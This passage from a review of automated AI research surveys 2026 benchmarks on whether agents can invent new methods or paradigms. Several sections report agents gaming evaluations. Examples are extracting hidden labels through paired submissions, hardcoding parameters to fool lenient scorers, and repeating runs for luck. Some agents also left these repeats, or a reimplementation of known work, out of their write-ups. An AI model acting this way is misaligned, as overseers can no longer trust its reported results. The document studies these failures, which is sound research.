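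The gain is very large, but part of it is specific to the setting. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set. Their best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. There were also false negatives. Ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models, but the researchers think these ideas might work on more capable ones.

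The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one.
- On coding, they ran the candidate programs to see which worked, which bypassed both models.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They extracted hidden test labels by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and checking which version scored higher.

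None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting. If they are right, auto-research is already strong wherever a good metric exists, and a level 4 search would have to automate the scarce skill of designing evaluations.

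### A fixed test outside the loop

The simplest way to stop the regress is to let a loop revise its working score while keeping an outside test fixed. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that did this while post-training a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public reasoning contest. In each round, eight agents tried different changes, and another agent rewrote the search policy for the next round. The system had access to both an internal development score and its score on the contest's leaderboard.

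| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal score and the leaderboard score rose together until the third round. The agents then found ways to raise the model's score on equation puzzles, its weakest subject, from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. This sharply raised the internal score but barely changed the leaderboard score. When the agents gave those puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not. For the last round, the system stopped aiming for higher internal scores and looked for changes that might lower them while improving the leaderboard score. It finished eighth of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader.

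This is a documented version of the arithmetic example, since a loop that used only its internal score would have chosen the third round's model over the fourth's. Shi and colleagues argue that the system went beyond optimisation and "changed what counted as evidence". That is partly right, but people had already told it that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a gap between the scores was worth watching. It could detect that its proxy was bad because it had a better measure that it couldn't alter. The final gain is also only 0.01, in a single campaign that checked the leaderboard every round.

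*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which the target benchmark stays fixed but the loop can change what it observes. When progress stalls, the system first breaks the overall score down by type of failure, then adds harder questions, then adds related tasks. After each change it starts a new record of progress, so it never compares scores from different sets of observations. Every model is still tested on the original benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, each with its own run, this system averaged 73.7, compared with 66.4 for a loop given only the benchmark score and a similar amount of training data. A stalled loop may therefore need only more detailed information about the same goal, which is much easier to find than a new goal.

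Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go further and replace the judge itself. One of their searches improves agents that write scientific papers, a task with no benchmark, together with agents that review them. It works in stretches called epochs:

1. One reviewer stays frozen for the whole epoch and grades every writer.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops new reviewers and tests them against a fixed set of papers that people had accepted or rejected.
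3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over only if it has done better on that set.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

The last step neither keeps nor rescales the old scores, because doing so would mix evidence from two different standards. As a result, the search can identify the best writer of an epoch but not the best writer overall. To compare writers from different epochs, Iacob and colleagues had to use a fixed panel of outside AI judges. The panel accepted 40.5% of papers from the writers that evolved alongside their reviewers, compared with 21.8% from the baseline.

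On coding tasks, where tests exist, adding an evolving reviewer raised the pass rate on unseen tasks from 75.0% to 82.1%. These are good results for revising a metric, but the method selected each new reviewer for its agreement with past human decisions. It can therefore find a better way to measure what those people valued but cannot show that they valued the wrong thing.

### Letting objectives vote

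Zhang and colleagues wanted a search that could revise its objectives without relying on any one of them. They tested it on 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that many three-part conditions all hold. They used a "planted" version, in which each puzzle is built around a hidden solution, so a solution always exists. The search tried to improve a solver that simulates a physical system settling into an answer.

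Four GPT-5.2 agents share the work. One plans, one writes solvers, one writes new objectives, and a meta-agent reviews the objectives and steers the research. Each objective is a small program that turns a solver's test results into a score. The system combines them as follows:

1. Every objective scores every solver, and the system converts the scores to ranks, with 0 for the best.
2. For each pair of objectives, it computes Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they order the solvers identically and −1 if they order them in reverse.
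3. Each objective gets a weight proportional to max(m, 0) × 0.9ᵃ, where m is its median τ with the others and a is its age in rounds.
4. A solver's final score is the weighted average of its ranks, divided by the largest possible rank.

For example, an objective with a median agreement of 0.7 that is five rounds old gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.9⁵ = 0.41 before the weights are scaled to sum to one. A new objective with a median agreement of 0.6 gets 0.6, and one that mostly disagrees with the others gets zero. The meta-agent can then raise or lower these weights.

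The full search produced 414 solver designs and 42 objectives. Its top-ranked solver, design 340, took a median of about 655,000 steps to solve new puzzles with 2,560 variables. The original solver, after separate tuning, solved fewer than half of them in 25 million steps, so the median improved more than 38-fold.

It is much less clear that the voting caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues ran further searches from the same starting solver, each producing 166 new designs. They judged the designs by "reach", the largest puzzle size at which a design solves more than half of the puzzles within its budget. The starting solver had a reach of 453.

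| Objective guiding the search | Final reach |
|---|---|
| Voting, with the meta-agent | 1,280 |
| Voting, without the meta-agent | 905 |
| One fixed objective written by an expert, first run | 2,560 |
| The same fixed objective, second run | 640 |

One of the runs with a fixed human objective found the fastest solver overall, and the other did worse than either voting run. There were too few runs, and their results varied too much, to show which approach is better on average. To compare the searches, Zhang and colleagues also had to choose reach themselves and hold it fixed.

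Agreement among objectives caught one clear mistake, which is some evidence that it tracks real progress. The expert's objective predicts performance on large puzzles from results on smaller ones. It ranked design 247 second, even though nobody had tested that design on puzzles with more than 320 variables, while the vote among objectives ranked it 172nd.

But agreement between objectives is informative only if they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always err together. Here the same language model wrote nearly all the objectives. Twenty-three similar ones held 74% of the weight, or 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments, and the combined ranking correlated at 0.96 with the expert objective the search started from.

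All the search's tests also used puzzles with a planted solution, so voting among the objectives could not have revealed poor performance on other puzzles. On hard puzzles without a planted solution, design 340 needed about 124,000 steps, while the tuned original needed 71,000. Agreement seems useful for filtering out odd objectives, but it is weak evidence that the majority measure the right thing.

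In the same search, a design that scored worse than its predecessors led to better ones. By design 285, the line leading to design 340 had become very complicated, with 24 adjustable settings. Design 298 cut these to 13, but its reach was only 640, compared with 1,280 for earlier designs in the line. A loop that reverts every change that scores worse would have discarded design 298. This search kept it as a possible parent, and its descendants reached 1,810.

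### Agents that write their own tests

Another approach, described in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), lets an agent choose an open problem and write the program that checks the answers. The system starts from a goal in plain English and has no human step after that. The agent also finds the best known result and writes examples that the checker should accept or reject. A program that the agents can't edit runs the checker on those examples. A second agent tries to fool the checker with invalid answers. After the search, an agent that has never seen the checker writes its own and uses it to test the winning answer again.

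In three autonomous runs, which cost about $27 in total, the system only tied the existing record each time. The safeguards prevented one false discovery. In the first run, the agent took the record for a certain error-correcting code to be 215 codewords, a figure from a recent paper. The auditing agent found a public code with 223, which a search against the old figure could have rediscovered and reported as a new record.

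The second run was less reassuring because the agent wrote the scoring range backwards. The task was to find a sorting network for 31 inputs with fewer than 180 comparators. A poor network with 186 comparators scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. Every check missed the error because they all tested whether the checker accepted valid answers, not whether it ranked better ones higher. The mistake did no harm, since no agent found a network with 179 comparators, but it is a small example of the central difficulty, because nothing inside the system distinguished the reversed goal from a correct one.

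Ganesan reports four advances on open problems in quantum information, but a person chose the problems and wrote the checkers. Agents in that work also gamed lenient scorers four times. One agent, asked for the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, reduced the parameter count to one by rewriting four other parameters as constants in the code. The agents disclosed this loophole when asked about risks.

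The Infinity Machine chooses its own problem, but within limits that people set. In the first run, its instructions required a problem with a known record that a program can check exactly, and in the other two they also named the table of records to search, so people had already decided what would count as progress. This is typical of the field. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that more than two-thirds of the self-improving systems it surveys check their results against a closed, machine-checkable target, and attributes this more to ease of checking than to researchers' interests.

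### Separate signals for steering and for judging

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research agents rely too heavily on one score, using it both to guide the search and to certify the result. It suggests copying fuzz testing, which finds bugs by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so a fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reached and builds on those that reached new parts. This record guides the search, while a separate detector checks for bugs.

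For research, the equivalent would be an easily computed signal of what each experiment taught the agent, such as ruling out an explanation or locating a boundary. It would have to be informative for every candidate, track real progress and resist gaming. Final validation would be an audit in Chen and colleagues' sense. He and colleagues show why this matters by citing an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. Agents picked their final entries by validation score, and would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked the entries that did best on the hidden test.

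He and colleagues also tried the idea on an agent that has to discover the laws of a simulated world. After each experiment, the agent saw how badly its current law fitted its own data and which conditions it had already explored. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, an agent without this information submitted a law of the wrong form and scored 0.4 for its explanation, below the pass mark of 0.75. With the information, the agent noticed in the fourth round that its fit was far worse than noise could explain, changed its hypothesis and scored 1.0. They rightly present this as an existence proof, since it rests on two runs in one world.

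The proposal should help level 4 searches indirectly, because a dense signal can keep a promising but immature idea in the search until a proper test is practical. But it assumes that someone has declared the problem, and He and colleagues say it doesn't cover an agent that redefines what counts as a problem or a discovery.

### When the question itself goes stale

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls the remaining difficulty "frame lock-in". A loop can have accurate scores, varied ideas and a sound outside test, and still be working on a question that is no longer worth answering. The metrics a loop already tracks can reveal other failures, as when a measure of diversity falls because a model's outputs have become repetitive, but they can't reveal this one because they all assume the question is the right one. In the arithmetic example, a loop could check bits per byte on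 fresh, protected web text for years without any sign that it should have been measuring reasoning.

An outside test doesn't remove this problem. Amazon's system could detect that its internal score had drifted from the leaderboard, but nothing in its data could have shown that the contest's puzzles were a poor guide to useful reasoning.

The survey cites scattered evidence for lock-in and calls the problem under-studied. In the most direct result it cites, agents that inherit a record of earlier failed attempts work faster, but the record can also keep a capable agent from leaving the approach those attempts took. If that holds generally, the shared records that make auto-research efficient could also make a change of paradigm less likely.

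The survey also separates two skills that people tend to lump together as research taste. Judging whether a proposed direction is sound can be tested, and language models are currently poor at it. On 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic compared with human reviewers. Noticing that a question no longer deserves an answer is harder to test, and the survey found no benchmark for it. It suggests a few things to measure, including:

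- whether a system ever drops a line of work whose score is still rising, and whether later results prove it right
- how much evidence it needs before it gives up an outdated objective
- which constraints it carries over when it reformulates its own task

The survey proposes a benchmark of deliberately stale or badly chosen objectives, which would score systems on whether they notice the flaw, and says researchers could build one today. It would be a useful start, but its designers could include only objectives they already know to be wrong, and a new paradigm might depend on abandoning an objective that everybody still trusts.

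## What tests show about agents inventing methods

Nobody has yet built the proposed benchmark of stale objectives. In their 2026 tests, researchers gave agents an easier task, in which people supply a sound objective and the agents have to find a better method for reaching it. An agent probably needs this ability to come up with a new paradigm, but it may also need much more.

### Matching an advance that people had made

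Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could match a real advance they had never read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, called InnovationEval. The advance was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch then compared their gains with SDPO's.

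GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Its gain was 35% of SDPO's on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded out-of-scope gains. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also inflated their results. When they ran out of progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised the problem, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs only in the hope of getting a luckier model. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, while Fable 5 gave them no more than a brief mention. Anyone delegating research to these agents would have to check every claim.

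Epoch then tested two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, but didn't mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

These follow-up runs make the 15% harder to interpret. If agents can't match SDPO even when they know how it works, the low score reflects trouble with execution as well as invention. The score also compares agents with a single published success. Human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours presumably often find nothing worth publishing, so the result doesn't show that a typical team would have done better.

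### Small pivots in place of rethinking

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no score to optimise. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is facing data unlike its training data.

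The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and full access to the web. Each had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who ran the test rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed.

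Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. The most important one for a search over paradigms is that the agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. In the tabular project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, after small tests. It used the remaining 110 hours to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent could have handed the question to a subagent with no memory of the failures, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

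The other four failures made a fresh start less likely:

- The agents misjudged what would count as good research. They relied on small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without much creativity. AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
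- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and the agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- They lost track of their instructions, including rules about exploration time and paper length. Both papers were over the conference's page limit.

Another run on the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, had most of the same problems. But this agent overspent instead of underspending, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

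Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The verdicts still seem sound, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The cause is less certain, because the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to their early conclusions, and because the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing.

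Better instructions may reduce some of this rigidity. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the software that runs another model as an agent. Among other changes, Claude added a reminder to check after every five saved changes whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger structural change. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to the faster language C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The improved software also helped on similar tasks but did not clearly help on unrelated ones. Switching programming languages is also much easier than thinking of a new research direction.

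### How much of the human record agents can match

Agents do much better when every experiment returns a reliable number. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect had agents make 153 attempts at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Most gains in this version come from improving the optimiser. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, while the best human recipe needs 2,600. They had eight GPUs and no internet access, and had to pass a test over eight training runs to claim a record.

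The table shows how much of that 690-step gap each model's best run closed. Prime Intellect let promising runs continue longer, so the last column, calculated from the published step counts, gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Share closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 40.6% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 35.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 23.9% |
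| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 33.6% | 27.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,110 | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,120 | 24.6% | 9.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,214 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,220 | 10.1% | run ended earlier |
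| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3,230 | 8.7% | run ended earlier |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | no record | – | – |

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the differences in their results came from how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against an idea. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, which a greedy loop like Karpathy's would usually miss.

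None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, since all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. Fable 5's 81.7% therefore mainly measures how well it can find, test and combine known kinds of improvement. Even without internet access, a model still has what it learned about optimisers in training.

Fable 5 succeeded here but failed in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which could have affected either result. A simpler explanation is that a model can do well in the speedrun through many small gains, while matching SDPO probably required one good idea and a working implementation.

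### Whether the methods generalise and scale

A speedrun recipe may work only for the model it was tuned on. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could invent methods that work more widely. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and weather prediction. In each task, the agent may change one component, such as a loss function or part of the architecture. The agent sees the code of at least three strong human methods, and the benchmark scores the agent's own method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

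On each measurement, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50 out of 100. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, so a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing very well in another. A method that scores 60, 60 and 10 gets (60 × 60 × 10)^(1/3) ≈ 33, whereas an ordinary average would give it 43.

Each agent could take 20 actions and run three tests before submitting.

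| Model | First attempt | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |

The best human methods average less than 50 because different methods often do best in different settings. Opus 4.6 beat them in optimisation (50.1 to 41.3) and robotics (45.6 to 41.7) but trailed in the other ten areas.

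Lyu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for a new method with one that asked for the best engineering. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both. The weaker models did better when they were free to tune. Human experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they were shown. Really new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help.

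The results on generalisation are more encouraging. For each task, the team marked one setting as unlike the rest, and for most models the performance gap between that setting and the others shrank as the agent refined its method. But this depended on the agent seeing enough variety. When the team hid one of three settings and either ran a long evolutionary search or trained the model on the feedback, scores held up or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one.

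On scaling, four of the five agents did worse when they had more control over their experiments. In five language-model tasks, the team replaced two of the three full-sized tests with an equal amount of compute that the agent could divide among models of 51 million to 345 million parameters. Human researchers usually work this way, but only GPT-5.4 improved. The others apparently did worse because they chose uninformative experiments or read too much into small ones.

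But MLS-Bench can't fully establish that a method scales. Lyu and colleagues shrank an experiment only if the smaller version still ranked the known human methods in their published order. That check is sensible for methods similar to the known ones, but it could be misleading for a radically different one, as small tests would have been for the Vision Transformer.

### How often agents change the learning algorithm

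*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change the existing learning algorithm, which they must do to invent a new one. The researchers gave agents ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm, and told them to improve the algorithm. The agent had four hours on one GPU. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent couldn't use.

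Of the 263 submissions with a change that could be classified, 141 kept the way the model learns and altered things like the length of training, the learning rate or the choice of checkpoint. The other 122, or 46%, changed the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule or the data. Only 21 submissions changed the data, so at least 101 changed the loss, the source of supervision or the update rule.

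Agents changed how the model learns far more often when they reasoned longer. They did so in 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning setting and 64% at the highest.

The scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.1 means the submission matched the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best value the metric could take. The six systems averaged 0.166, and the best, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Chi and colleagues point out that even Opus 5 covered less than a fifth of the distance from the original algorithm to the optimum. But on some tasks no method could reach the optimum. On one, a language model would have to predict every token of a text with complete certainty. A more informative figure is that 124 of 290 attempts scored below the original algorithm, although some of these failed to produce a model.

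Submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. The gap is partly due to stronger agents making such changes more often, and partly due to a single task in which a model learns to solve puzzles over several moves. The original code for this task used GRPO, which the agents with perfect scores replaced with imitation learning. They generated many puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves. Without this task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

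The switch to imitation learning was clever and did change the training objective, but it used a technique researchers have known for many years. It worked because a program could compute the best moves, and most research problems have no such program.

### How rare new methods are, for agents and people

Li, Yang and colleagues tried to count new methods directly. They gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 36 tasks with time limits of two to twelve hours. Seven of the tasks were about developing models, and the rest covered faster software, GPU code and puzzles. Each model tried each task three times, as part of a wider study that cost about $100,000 in model use. Opus 4.8 then sorted each model's best solution to each task into categories, and the researchers checked every solution it labelled novel.

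Of these 252 solutions, 111 added several known techniques to a standard approach. Sixteen exploited a loophole in the evaluation, and only three were novel. None of those three came from the models with the highest scores. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how objects were moving and warping the previous frame to match. The components were familiar, but the agent approached the problem in an unusual way. The count of novel solutions could be slightly low, because the researchers didn't recheck solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled as ordinary.

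Whether three out of 252 is low depends on how often people invent something under the same conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides that comparison by giving AI models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one GPU. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Both groups only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did all the programming.

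Fable 5.0, with web access, then compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature and put each into one of four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed ones combine published components in a new way.
- Modified ones change the structure of at least one component.
- Invented ones contain at least one component that doesn't exist in the literature.

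None of the 540 was invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. With 40 GPU-hours and a clear target, combining known techniques is probably the sensible strategy for anyone, so the lack of invention reflects the task more than the models.

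Agents can also beat people on short, measurable tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. But each researcher had at most eight hours, and the agents could test their methods against benchmarks throughout the search.

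### Why a new paradigm would not show up in these tests

All of these tests measure how well agents invent methods within an existing paradigm, and none measures whether they can discover a new one. The agents improve a language model's post-training, a small model's optimiser or one component of a known system. Most of the tests also use metrics on which existing methods have been refined for years. The first version of a better paradigm could easily score worse than those methods, so an agent that proposed one would probably get a poor result.

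New paradigms are also too rare to expect in samples of this size. If one human research project in 10,000 leads to a new paradigm, agents exactly as inventive as people would produce an average of 0.05 paradigms in 540 submissions, so the most likely count would be zero. The tests therefore can't show that agents are unable to discover paradigms, but they do show that agents rarely produce even modest new methods in short projects. That is some reason to doubt that larger discoveries are close.

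The budgets are tiny compared with a laboratory's, and none of the tests includes the strongest models of December 2026.

| Test | Strongest models | Budget for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU credits |
| Prime Intellect | Fable 5, Opus 5 | Eight GPUs for up to nine days |
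| Lyu and colleagues | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three tests of the method |
| Chi and colleagues | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Four hours on one GPU, then up to twelve for the final run |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Two to twelve hours |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 40 GPU-hours |

If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours come to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/23,000 of a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. OpenRSI, an open research project, has published larger sample tasks that would use between about 5,800 and 20,900 GPU-hours per run. Agents could then check whether an idea still works at a larger scale, but these tasks also start from human recipes and use fixed scores.

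### Whether newer models do better

Scores on these tests mostly rise from one generation of models to the next. In Prime Intellect's study, GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of the human gap and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. Kimi K2.7 closed 7.2%, while its successor closed 45.8% with the same agent software and 52.2% with Prime Intellect's own. But Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5, though its best run lasted only about 14 hours, and GLM 5.3 set no record, while GLM 5.2 had closed 20.3% of the gap.

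Agents scored low on earlier tests, but those tests used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entrants in machine learning competitions. In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), a GPT-5 agent beat the baseline in only one of 15 runs, although that run also beat the human reference solution.

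TasteVal gives the clearest trend, because Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models from 2023 to 2026 on the same tasks. Their main measure is a multiplier that compares how efficiently a model and the best human expert use experiments. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

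Recent models have become much faster at reaching good solutions, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The slower trend seems more relevant to a search over paradigms, because running known kinds of experiment faster doesn't help much if the models never come up with the idea that matters.

The kinds of ideas that models propose show modest signs of change. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission among the 30 that Jaffe and Sherburn labelled for it. Such submissions have since become more common. None of the labelled submissions was classed as invented, even as the best models overtook the experts on efficiency. But AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the lack of invented submissions may reflect how these tasks reward research more than a general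 inability to be original.

In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks and told the agents only that a hidden score existed. The agents had to build their own measure of progress, and did so in almost every run. This comes closer than the other tests to a search that has to choose its own metric. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5, an older model, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

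Opus 4.5 mostly built its measures by setting aside part of its own training data, and the resulting scores were often poor predictors of the hidden score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained. This is an improvement in judging progress without a given score. But people had still chosen the goal, and the agent only had to guess how they would measure it.

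AI may be improving more slowly at choosing research questions. Outside machine learning, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did, but mostly didn't choose better questions.

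## The argument that improving the present recipe will not be enough

Agents are improving quickly at research that a score can confirm, and more slowly at the rest. Some sceptics expect AI to take over the work of improving language models, do it well, and still not reach general intelligence. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most research within the present paradigm is verifiable, so AI can automate it.
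2. Automation will quickly bring the paradigm to its limit.
3. That limit falls short of general intelligence.
4. Therefore something has to search outside the paradigm.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, expects language models to automate research within their own paradigm, but calls that paradigm "AGI-incomplete". Laboratories could then "skip to the end" of the paradigm without reaching AGI. The commenter thinks much of today's research consists of recombining small variations on known techniques, building training environments and doing fairly shallow mathematics, all of which can be checked.

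Thane Ruthenis, who defends a version of the argument, set out four scenarios in October 2025. Their names come from a metaphor in which language models are sleepwalking, acting out patterns from their training without understanding the current situation.

| Scenario | Can language models automate their own improvement? | Can the paradigm reach general intelligence? | Must something search outside it? |
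|---|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Yes | Yes, by steady progress from today's models | No |
| Impending awakening | Yes | Yes, after a sudden jump | No |
| Sleepwalking singularity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dead to the world | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns are opposites, so the conclusion depends only on the third premise. The first premise is true in three scenarios, but in two of them nobody needs a new paradigm. Ruthenis thought "dead to the world" was by far the most likely scenario. There the first premise is false, but the conclusion still holds, and people do the searching. Automated research could therefore succeed for years without showing whether the paradigm has a ceiling. The first two premises mainly affect how soon anyone would find out whether it does.

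### What the first two premises assume

Verifiability helps because an agent that usually fails is still useful if a reliable check can identify its successes. If an agent finds a real improvement in 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, which the check can then identify. Without the check, the good attempt would be hard to tell from the bad ones. Ruthenis similarly argues that when an agent gets stuck in an unproductive loop, the system can discard the failed run and start another.

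The auto-research loops of Karpathy and of Ning and colleagues already work this way, so the first premise is well supported for small models. It is less certain when a check requires a full-sized training run, or when agents learn to game the score, as they did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments.

Ruthenis also says that in-paradigm research needs no genuine innovation "by definition". This makes the first premise easy to defend but the paradigm's limit hard to locate, because the limit moves when a new idea becomes part of the recipe, as happened with the reward stage.

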